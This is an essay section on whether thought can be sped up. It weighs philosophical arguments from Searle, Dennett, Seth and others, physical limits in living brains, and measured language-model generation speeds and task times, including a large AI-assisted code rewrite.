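Penrose and Hameroff look for what makes the brain special in quantum physics. Other writers find it in ordinary biology, in the membranes, salty fluids and chemistry of living cells. If thought can't be separated from that material, the material may also limit how fast thought can go. Most of them are more interested in consciousness than in speed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote most directly about speed, in an argument against John Searle, the best known of these writers.

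### Searle's causal powers

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined a man who speaks only English, alone in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the man answers them by using the rules to match symbols by shape. His answers are so good that the people outside think he knows Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word of it. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to produce understanding, and that a machine that understood would need causal powers equal to those of a brain.

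The New Atlantis' *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* identifies a gap in this argument. Even if one program only appears to understand, others might really understand. Searle originally compared his story to one existing program, which answered questions about simple tales, and later applied it to all programs.

Even if Searle's argument is correct, it doesn't limit the speed of thought. He allowed that machines other than brains might have the right causal powers, and he didn't say how fast those powers must work. According to Dennett, he also conceded that a device made of silicon chips might perfectly mimic a brain's responses in real time. Having conceded this, he had little reason to deny that a better device could respond ten times faster, though he would have doubted that it understood anything.

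### Dennett's argument from speed

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, suspected that many people accepted Searle's conclusion because they confused it with a more defensible one. Searle claimed that no program could, by itself, produce mental states that are about something. The more defensible claim is that no digital computer could control "the swift, intelligent, intentional activity exhibited by normal human beings". Dennett wasn't convinced that this was true, but he thought it would be foolish to bet against it.

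He began from the idea that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to act is not intelligent in practice, however complex its brain. Speed matters relative to the surroundings, so if everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

Dennett then asked which kinds of machine would be fast enough. In a flat brain, even five parts can't all be wired to one another without wires crossing. Signals could take turns at the crossings, so a flat brain could compute anything a three-dimensional one can, but more slowly. Similarly, a computer that does one thing at a time can in principle compute whatever a parallel machine can, but it would take far too long on tasks such as recognising patterns or searching memory. Dennett concluded that human-like behaviour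 probably requires hardware with a great many parts working at once.

That hardware could still be electronic, but Dennett used an idea from the biologist Jacques Monod to argue that it might have to be organic. Suppose each neuron uses its enzymes and other large molecules to compute when to fire. A chip simulating the neuron would have to track all those molecules with components much bigger than the molecules. It might then take longer to work out the next spike than the neuron takes to produce it. In the earlier example of a neuron simulated on a 1 GHz chip, the simulation lost its entire speed advantage once it needed time steps as short as 0.1 microseconds.

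The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás had given Dennett a good objection to this. Single molecules react quickly, but their effects must spread through the cell and grow much stronger before they can change a spike, which would use up the time saved. Dennett admitted that his argument was inconclusive at best and "very likely forlorn". Still, he said that if he ever saw something move about as cleverly as C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, he would bet a considerable sum that an organic brain controlled it.

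Dennett treated Searle's point as an empirical one about speed. He imagined two machines running the same program, one of them built from beer cans and string and a million times slower than the other. Only the fast machine could guide a body through the world, so he was willing to call it a mind and to say that the slow one was not. The causal power that matters to Dennett is speed, which people can measure. Searle's causal powers need not affect behaviour, and Dennett complained that Searle could not say how anyone would test for them.

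Some parts of the argument have held up better than others. Dennett cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the 1980s. The computing power a given sum could buy had been growing tenfold about every seven years, a rate that would close the gap in about 2022. Sejnowski doubted that existing electronic technology could close it and suggested computing with light. Nvidia's H100, an electronic chip, reached roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2022.

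Dennett's bet looks worse, because language models hold fluent conversations on digital chips. He would already have lost a bet about C-3PO's ability to converse, though not necessarily one about the rest of what the robot does. But these models don't simulate neurons, so their success doesn't show whether a computer could simulate the molecules inside a cell in real time. The Fudan simulation of a whole human brain ran at least 65 times slower than real time, even though its simulated neurons were very simple.

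If Monod's idea were right, living tissue might be the fastest hardware we have today for human thought. To show that nothing could ever be faster, Dennett would have needed to argue that no possible device can carry out a neuron's chemistry faster than the neuron does, and he didn't make that argument.

### Learning that dies with its hardware

Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation, described in 2022, ties thought to its material in another way. An ordinary program is immortal in the sense that it can run on any compatible computer and so outlast the machine it was written on. Hinton considered hardware whose parts all differ slightly. A network that learns on such hardware comes to rely on the quirks of its own parts, so its learned connection strengths are "only useful for that specific hardware instance" (Hinton, quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*),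 and the learning is lost when the hardware fails.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) describes circuits that Adrian Thompson designed by evolutionary search in the 1990s. Thompson used FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips that now run the fastest digital simulations of cortex. Some of the circuits depended on where their components sat in relation to the chip's power supply. Others worked only at certain room temperatures, and Thompson tried to fix this by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures.

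Seth suspects that brains compute in this mortal way, if they compute at all. A digital computer uses energy to keep each 1 a 1 and each 0 a 0, which lets a program do the same thing on every machine. Brains use so little energy that he doubts they could do this.

Mortal computation doesn't have to be slow. Each BrainScaleS-2 chip needs its own calibration settings, and the chips run 1,000 times faster than biology. But mortal computation is hard to copy. Suppose engineers recorded the strengths of all the synapses in a mathematician's brain and loaded them into a faster device whose parts had different quirks. The device would probably produce nonsense. To make the copy work, the engineers would also have to measure each neuron's quirks and correct for them. They could instead let the device learn mathematics for itself, but then it wouldn't be continuing the mathematician's train of thought.

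### Brains that no program can match

The mathematician Ronald Cicurel and the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis made a stronger claim in their 2015 book *The Relativistic Brain*. The Nicolelis Lab says the book refutes the possibility that any Turing machine, the mathematical model of a digital computer, could simulate the human brain's capacities. Both men have unexpected backgrounds for this view. Cicurel was a founder of the Blue Brain project, which tried to build a synthetic brain, according to a review by João Marcos da Silva Dantas. Nicolelis built a brain-controlled exoskeleton that a paralysed man used to kick a football at the World Cup. Kathleen Miles, who interviewed him, remarked that you wouldn't expect him to call something impossible.

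If this view is right, simulating the brain on a digital computer can't speed up human thought. As with Penrose's theory, though, a device that worked the way the brain does could still run faster.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru take a milder position, which they call biological computationalism. In *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, Milinkovic (2026) explains that brains compute, but not in the way computers do. Spikes are separate events, yet they depend on voltages and chemical concentrations that vary continuously. A brain's program also can't be cleanly separated from its hardware, so changing the tiny channels in a neuron's membrane changes the computation itself. Milinkovic attributes much of this to a shortage of energy. For example, some neurons never spike but pass on smoothly varying voltages, which can carry more information per second while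 using less energy.

In Milinkovic and Aru's talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic says that for a brain "computational time is physical time". Seth makes a similar argument in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. In an algorithm, only the order of the steps matters, so a microsecond or a million years could pass between one step and the next without changing the computation. A living brain can't pause like that, because its cells must constantly repair themselves to stay alive.

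These remarks support the conclusion that the relative timing of the brain's processes matters, which it clearly does, since a spike that arrives too late can change what a neuron does. But time rescaling preserves relative timing. Thought would have a fixed speed only if it depended on absolute durations, so that a process lasting 10 milliseconds could not do the same job in 1 millisecond. None of these writers argues for that, and the finches whose songs slowed almost evenly when their brains were cooled are evidence against it, at least for song.

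Milinkovic denies that energy limits are "simply a matter of speed". He means that a shortage of energy shapes what a brain computes, so extra energy would not just make the same computation go faster. This is a plausible account of how brains came to be as they are, but a copy of a brain running ten times faster could have the same shortage. It would use 200 watts instead of 20 and fire ten times as many spikes a second, so it would have the same amount of energy for each spike.

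Milinkovic and Aru also don't insist on living tissue. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of theories of consciousness, notes that they allow that other materials could work if they computed in the brain's style. The BrainScaleS chips already combine separate spikes with continuous voltages. These chips lack the brain's deep mixing of chemistry and computation, but Milinkovic and Aru give no reason why a device with that mixing would have to run at the brain's speed.

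In reply to their theory, the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) takes up the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question of why the material should matter for consciousness when it doesn't seem to matter for other brain functions, such as controlling movement. Finding a proof may be more like controlling movement in this respect, because other people can check whether the brain or the machine has succeeded.

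In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) also thinks that biology matters more for feeling than for intelligence. He focuses on slow electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain as charged particles move back and forth through cell membranes. A fly's rhythms show which object it is attending to, and people do better at some memory tasks when a device on the scalp makes a slow rhythm more synchronized. Godfrey-Smith stresses how uncertain this field is, and many neuroscientists regard the rhythms as a by-product.

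A computer can calculate such a rhythm without anything inside it oscillating that way. Godfrey-Smith thinks a machine with real rhythms would need different hardware, with something like cell membranes. But the electronic membranes on the Heidelberg chips already run faster than living ones, and rhythms that depended on such membranes could be faster too.

### Processes with their own rates

Living tissue is much harder to speed up. If someone made neurons spike ten times faster, several other processes in the brain would not automatically speed up too.

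One is diffusion, the random wandering by which molecules spread through a fluid. A wandering molecule keeps doubling back, so the time t it needs to cover a distance L grows with the square of the distance:

t ≈ L²/D.

The diffusion constant D measures how quickly the molecule spreads. For a small molecule in water, it is roughly 1,000 square micrometres per second, which gives the times below. Molecules in crowded tissue take longer.

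| Distance | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 micrometres | Gap between two neurons at a synapse | 0.4 microseconds |
| 10 micrometres | Width of a small neuron's cell body | 0.1 seconds |
| 100 micrometres | Several cells away | 10 seconds |
| 1 millimetre | Part of the way through the cortex | 17 minutes |

Diffusion across a synapse is so quick that it would hardly limit a faster brain, but diffusion over longer distances would limit it more. Seth cites the example of nitric oxide, which he takes from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Nitric oxide carries signals between neurons and passes through cell membranes, so it can affect cells that share no synapse with its source.

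To make diffusion ten times faster, a bioengineer would have to either increase the diffusion constant tenfold or shorten distances to about a third (1/√10) of their length. Heating water from body temperature to boiling point would only roughly triple the constant. Shortening every distance that much would reduce the brain to about a thirtieth of its volume, and some parts can't shrink. A cell membrane is two molecules thick, so no one could make it a third as thick from the same molecules.

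Chemistry inside the cell can also be slow. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* describes an enzyme, protein kinase A, that gradually compares a neuron's activity with that of the cells it signals to. When the comparison reaches a certain point, it triggers a change in the network. If neurons spiked ten times faster but the enzyme worked at its usual speed, the comparison would include ten times as many spikes before triggering a change.

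Electric fields are a different case. A field crosses the brain almost instantly, but the membranes it acts on take time to respond. Nautilus' *Are the Brain’s Electromagnetic Fields the Seat of Consciousness?* reports a 2019 experiment on mouse brain tissue, in which slow oscillations of less than one cycle a second triggered activity in neurons that no synapses connected. A simple membrane with a time constant τ follows a rhythm of f cycles a second with a relative strength of

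1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²).

A membrane with a time constant of 20 milliseconds responds to a rhythm of one cycle a second at 99% of full strength. If the rhythm sped up tenfold and the membrane did not, its response would fall to 62%, so the field would arrive on time but have less effect.

Blood supply would be a more immediate problem. A human brain receives about three quarters of a litre of blood a minute. At ten times the speed, and with the same energy per spike, it would need 7.5 litres a minute, which is more than the heart of a resting adult pumps to the whole body. The flow would also have to adjust faster. Blood flow to an active brain area normally peaks about five seconds after the activity begins, which would feel like 50 seconds to a person thinking ten times faster.

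Long-term memory depends on protein synthesis, and cells build proteins by adding about five amino acids a second. A protein of 500 amino acids therefore takes about 100 seconds. In the theory behind the calcium rule tested on BrainScaleS-2, the proteins must arrive before a synapse's temporary tag fades. Suppose the tag normally lasts an hour and the proteins take 40 minutes. If everything except protein synthesis sped up tenfold, the tag would fade after six minutes, long before the proteins arrived, so the person would think faster but form few lasting memories.

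For living brains, these processes nearly supply the premise missing from the argument against speeding up thought. A brain made of the same molecules could not run ten times faster, because too many things it relies on would fall behind. But each of these processes has a possible substitute outside living tissue. Wires could carry the chemical messages, a power supply could replace the blood supply, and BrainScaleS-2 runs its model of tags and proteins at 1,000 times biological speed. The dispute is then over whether a system with those substitutes would still be thinking.

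### Simulated molecules

A digital simulation avoids the limit on diffusion because nothing in it diffuses. The diffusion constant is a number in the program, and a simulated molecule reaches its destination as soon as the computer finishes the necessary updates. If a real molecule takes ten seconds to get there and the computer takes one second to calculate the movement, the simulation is ten times faster.

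The updates may be expensive, though. Seth relays Cao's point that a silicon replacement for a brain would have to detect nitric oxide, real or simulated, at an infeasible number of places. A rough calculation suggests that this depends on how much detail is needed. Divide a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres into cubes 10 micrometres wide, and there are 1.2 trillion of them. A simple program moves some of the chemical between neighbouring cubes about 60 times per biological second. At ten operations per cube, the total is

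1.2 × 10¹² × 60 × 10 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per biological second.

That is about a twenty-thousandth of the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second that Zanichelli and colleagues estimated for a detailed model of the whole brain. If the cubes were 1 micrometre wide, there would be 1,000 times as many, and each would need 100 times as many updates. Modelling one chemical would then take five times as much computing as modelling the rest of the brain.

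Coarse cubes may often be enough, since the concentration of a chemical that has spread far varies only gradually from place to place. Slow signals may also carry little information. AI Impacts' *Glial Signaling* looked at the slow calcium signals of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and found little reason to suspect that glia pass information to one another at a high rate.

Seth also thinks a silicon replacement would fail because some neurons appear to fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful by-products of their metabolism, so a perfect artificial neuron would need a metabolism too. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to put a chip among living cells, but a simulation of the whole brain could give each neuron a number representing its by-products and make it fire when the number got too high.

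Seth would not accept that a brain simulation was conscious, however accurate it was. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything inside the computer wet, because rain requires real water, and he thinks consciousness may similarly depend on being alive. He treats intelligence differently because it is mainly about what a system can do. Computers really do play chess, and he allows that a good enough simulation of an intelligent process could itself be intelligent, though some biological forms of intelligence might be impossible to simulate.

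Searle would go further than Seth and say that the simulated mathematician didn't understand the proof. Seth could accept that the machine had reasoned its way to the proof in an hour, and doubt only that it had experienced anything during that hour.

### How long the hour would feel

If the machine were conscious, we could also ask how long the hour would seem to last. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguish objective time from a mind's subjective rate of time. An uploaded mind running 1,000 times faster than a human brain could read the newspaper before a dropped mug hit the floor.

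They argue that when the length of an experience matters morally, its subjective length is what counts. For example, if this upload were sentenced to two years in prison by the clock, it would experience 2,000 years. A sentence of two subjective years would be over in about 17.5 hours.

All this assumes that experience keeps pace with processing, but according to some theories of consciousness, there would be no experience to speed up. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, regardless of the program it runs. Supporters of the theory hold that conventional computers have almost none of this integration, even when they simulate a brain exactly. On their view, an upload on such a computer could do a week's thinking in an hour without experiencing any of it.

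A physical copy of the brain might do better, since its parts could affect one another much as neurons do. According to the theory, a system is conscious at the timescale where its integration is greatest. If every process in the copy ran 1,000 times faster, that timescale should be 1,000 times shorter, so experience would speed up along with thought.

The matter would be hard to settle by asking the simulation. If the simulation reproduced everything the mathematician would say, it would report that the hour had felt like a week, whether or not it had felt anything.

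## Language models: similar tasks done by a different architecture

Unlike the fast simulated mathematician, language models already exist. They write programs, prove theorems and answer exam questions, and they were built without copying a brain. This makes them a test of the fourth route to faster thinking, which is to do the same work with a different architecture.

### One token after another

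A language model consists of layers of artificial neurons with billions of connections between them. Its developers adjust the strengths of these connections, called weights, until the model predicts well how a text continues. To answer a question, the program turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through the layers in order. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer. A model can process all of a question's tokens in parallel, because they are there from the start, but it can't choose the 500th token of its answer before the 499th.

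Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the same rule applies to every token of it. A model with 100 layers takes about 100 sequential steps per token, as many as Feldman and Ballard allowed for recognising a face. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning therefore takes about 100,000 sequential steps, so the relevant speed here is that of a single stream of tokens.

### From 54 to 17,000 tokens a second

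GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, produced 54 tokens a second when the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured it. That is close to the 50 that Erdil calculated for the models of early 2024. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so Astra writes around 40 words a second, while people speak about 2.5 and read about 4.

Faster services exist for customers who will pay for them. The table gives the speed of one stream on several kinds of hardware.

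| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Words per second | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard service | 54 | 40 | Independent firm |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | Nvidia GPUs | up to about 430 | 320 | Company |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Eight Nvidia GPUs | over 1,000 | 750 | Independent firm |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | Cerebras | up to 750 | 560 | Company |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras | 981 | 740 | Independent firm |
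| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 2,600 | Independent firm |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas HC1 | over 17,000 | 13,000 | Company |

The second row is based on *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026), which states that the Ultrafast version is up to eight times faster than the standard one. The third row is an older result from NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick*. NVIDIA's engineers partly got around the limit of one token at a time by having a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them together in one pass. When several guesses in a row were correct, the system produced several tokens in about the time of one.

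GPUs are slow at this task mainly because they keep the weights in separate memory and must fetch them again for every pass. Gemma 4 has 31 billion weights, which take up 31 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so fetching the weights takes about 9 milliseconds, which allows at most 108 passes a second. Adding GPUs helps only up to a point, because the chips have to synchronise after every layer, and beyond a certain number of chips this takes more time than they save (Cerebras, 2026).

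Low-delay chips keep the weights beside the circuits that use them. Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory spread among them. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds some of its layers and passes its results to the next. The same hardware runs Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), Kimi K2.6 generated 981 tokens a second, 6.7 times as many as on the fastest GPU cloud and 23 times as many as on the median provider.

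The Groq rack, which Nvidia now sells, has 256 chips that can together read Gemma's weights in less than a microsecond. Each token still takes 291 microseconds, partly because the layers have to run in order and the chips have to exchange results, which takes 350 nanoseconds each time. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia presents Groq 3 LPX architecture* (2026) points out that the testers sent the rack one request at a time, while the services they compared it with were handling many customers. The test is therefore a poor comparison of services, but sending one request at a time is the right way to measure how fast a single train of thought can go.

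Taalas goes furthest, by building a particular model's weights into the chip's circuits. At 13,000 words a second, the chip could write a 90,000-word novel in seven seconds. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers, so each takes less than 2 microseconds, whereas a neuron needs several milliseconds to pass on a result. The chip is a demonstration and the model is small and dated, but the chipmaker AMD valued the idea enough to buy the company, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported in August.

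GPT-5.6 Sol is the most useful case for the argument about speed, because it runs on both kinds of hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes it as up to 14 times faster on Cerebras than on the standard service. Cerebras used the same weights at the same precision, so this is a speed-up in the strict sense. Nobody can explain in detail how those weights produce a good or bad legal brief, but the engineers, like Turing's copyist at Manchester, did not need that explanation to do their work.

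### No law of nature

In a 2025 note, *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the writer Gwern argues that no law of nature limits a human-level AI to the speed of human thought. The chips of 2025 were far slower than they could be. A task that took 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware might take 10 milliseconds if engineers combined every improvement on Gwern's list. Virtual-reality headsets can already draw a new frame in that time.

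The factor of 150 is a guess, and the list mixes two ways of saving time. Raising the clock speed or wiring the weights into the hardware runs the same computation faster. Cutting unnecessary branches from the model's written reasoning, or training a small model to imitate a large one, replaces the computation with a shorter one. A mathematician sped up in the second way would finish a proof sooner but would have skipped some of the thinking.

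Gwern also suggests that speed can substitute for intelligence. A fast, weaker model can make ten attempts while a stronger one makes one, and a program can then choose the best of the ten. A robot hand with a fast camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by seeing its opponent's move as it forms, without any insight into the opponent. So a machine that beats people through speed may do very little of what people do when they think.

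### Faster tokens and finished work

Words per second is a poor measure of how fast someone thinks, as the example of the chess player who spent ten minutes on one move showed. The rate at which a language model finishes tasks is a better measure, and it increases by less than the rate at which the model produces tokens.

Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol on legal, financial and engineering assignments. The Ultrafast version finished them 5.6 times faster than the standard one, although it generated tokens up to 14 times faster. This would happen if, in an hour-long task, the standard version spent 53 minutes generating tokens and 7 minutes on everything else, such as waiting for a program it had started. Generating tokens 14 times faster would cut the 53 minutes to just under 4, for a total of about 11. Even if generating tokens took no time, the task would still take 7 minutes.

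Averages over many tasks can mislead in the other direction. In Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), the same model answers all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a doctoral-level test, in 11 hours and 11 minutes. That is 16 seconds a question if the model answered them one at a time, but nearly three minutes each if it worked on ten at once.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

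A much larger job shows how these effects combine. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code, and until 2026 it consisted mostly of 535,496 lines in a programming language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator (Sumner, 2026), describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, translated it into Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that Bun often had. The work took 11 days in May, with Sumner supervising. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do it by hand. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but his estimate isn't excessive. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes rewrites that teams expect to finish in nine months but that take more than two years.

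On Sumner's figures, the project finished about 33 times sooner than the human team would have. Very little of that came from faster serial work. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude were working at once, and altogether the copies wrote 690 million tokens. Cerebras' speed comparison implies that the released version of the model, Claude Fable 5, produces about 68 tokens a second. Sumner used an earlier version, but if it ran at a similar speed, then

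690,000,000 ÷ 68 ≈ 10 million seconds, or about 2,800 hours.

Three engineers working 2,000 hours each would have spent 6,000 hours. A single copy of Claude, writing nonstop, would therefore have needed a bit less than half as many working hours as one person. This estimate overstates Claude's speed because it leaves out the time for reading code and running tests. Most of the 33-fold gain came from running dozens of copies through nights and weekends.

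The copies also spent much of their time not writing. If all 64 had run for the full 11 days, each would have produced tokens for only about a sixth of that time. Sumner had left the computer's disk at its default speed, and one slow search could freeze everything for minutes. Early on, the copies undid each other's changes, until he banned them from using most of the commands for managing shared files. Some of Bun's tests take more than a minute, and the machine crashed several times while running them.

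The copies wrote the code quickly, adding nearly 800,000 lines on the first full day, counting rewrites, but none of the first draft worked. They spent the remaining days fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then failing tests. Each stage was faster than it would have been for people, but the stages had to happen in order, because the program had to compile before it could run, and it had to run before Claude could fix a failing test.

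The task also suited a machine unusually well, because the old program specified what the new one should do, and a test suite with over a million checks could detect errors without Sumner's help. He later found 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. The project doesn't show how quickly Claude could have designed the original Bun, which took Sumner a year.

A proof would be a closer match for the mathematician with a week of thinking to do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent results: AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and a computer-checked formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. But success on an open problem can't give a speed ratio, however short the machine's running time, because there is no human solving time to compare it with. The original Riemann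 hypothesis dates from 1859, but no one person thought about it for all 167 years, and nobody finished. A fair test needs a theorem that a person has also proved, the time each took, and the number of attempts the machine made in parallel.

### Questions that are easy for people

On some tasks, language models are slower than people. GPT-6 Astra takes at least 2.46 seconds to begin its answer, even when set to reason as little as possible, while people in conversation usually start to reply within a fraction of a second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took an average of about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes.

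Larger models are also slower. In the table of token speeds, the model with 8 billion weights is 17 times faster than the one with a trillion, though they ran on different chips. A Groq chip holds only half a gigabyte, so a trillion weights at one byte each would need about 2,000 chips, or eight full racks, and results would have to travel further. Developers have often used better hardware for larger models and longer reasoning, which may be why Astra is no faster than the models Erdil wrote about.

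Kelly and colleagues collected 544 questions, many with pictures, that should be easy for people. One is to count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The team kept a group of related questions only if at least three out of four people had answered its original version correctly and earlier AI models had sometimes failed. People took about a minute to answer a typical visual question. At their highest settings, the models produced from 204 tokens of reasoning per question (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 13,775 (Gemini 4 Hydrogen). Companies count these tokens differently, but at 54 tokens a second, 204 tokens would take 4 seconds and 13,775 would take more than 4 minutes. At the speed Cerebras reached with GPT-5.6 Sol, even 13,775 tokens would take only 18 seconds.

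The best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the questions were grouped into sets of four versions and each version had to be answered correctly four times, the top five models succeeded on an average of about 86% of the groups. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. *HumanSightBench*, a separate collection of 2,876 visual questions, also showed consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy.

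Extra reasoning helped little with visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues turned down the reasoning of Gemini 4 Carbon, its reliability fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. A long chain of written steps can correct an arithmetic mistake, but it can't easily recover a detail the model missed in the image, and running the chain faster wouldn't recover it either.

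Models are getting better at the visual questions, which counts against taking their errors as evidence that some kinds of thinking, such as seeing, need the brain's architecture. GPT-6 Astra was fully reliable on 73.9% of the visual groups, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, was fully reliable on 90.2%. People made mistakes too. The volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the selection favoured questions that people could answer.

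### From the same results to the same thinking

Premise 1 is that human thought depends on the brain's architecture. It can be read in two ways, and language models have very different implications for each.

If "human thought" means what thinking achieves, such as a translated program or a correct answer, then many tasks can already be done without the brain's architecture. Language models have no spikes or membranes, and their weights stay fixed while they run, yet they produce these results, often faster than people do.

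For most forecasting purposes, this reading matters most. Chalmers's speed explosion needs designers whose work speeds up as their hardware does, whether or not they think like people. A small part of that loop already exists. Harris quotes OpenAI's head of computing, who credits the company's own models with helping to speed up a model, Astra Ultrafast, by optimising the software behind it. Dennett cared about whether a mind could act in time, and would have had little patience with the complaint that the fast designer isn't a brain. The main reservations here are practical. Projects still wait for tests, machines and supervisors, and many tasks lack anything like Bun's million automatic checks.

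But "human thought" may instead refer to the particular train of thought in a person's head. In that case, a language model that finds the same proof by different steps is not an example of human thought sped up. Kelly and colleagues provide some evidence that the steps do differ. In their tests, people did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and logical ones, and the models did the reverse. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the altered detail, or had accepted a false premise. People make these mistakes too, so they are weaker evidence than the reversed order of difficulty.

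Even a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to how it reached its answer. Of 132 failures on simple text procedures, nearly all by small models, 42 were cases where the model worked out the correct result and then wrote down a different one.

The two readings differ for a mathematician who hands a problem to a language model. The mathematician gets the proof sooner but doesn't think any faster, just as if a quicker colleague had solved it. Taalas's chip therefore wouldn't help someone who hopes to live through a thousand years of thought in one calendar year.

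Another objection is that the models owe their abilities to brains, because they learned from text that people wrote. Claude's translation, for example, started from a program that a human team had spent years on. The objection is true, and it makes the models' success less surprising, but it concerns where their abilities came from rather than how fast they run. After training, the people who wrote the text don't limit a model's speed. The same weights run at 54 or 750 tokens a second, depending on the chip.

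Someone can defend premise 1 by adopting the second reading, which makes it close to true by definition, but that reading also narrows the conclusion. "Human thought cannot run faster" would then be compatible with machines that do a year of a mathematician's work in an afternoon, and most people who worry about fast minds, or look forward to them, are thinking of the work. On the same reading, people who predict fast uploads can't cite a language model's speed as evidence that a brain's own processes could run as fast.
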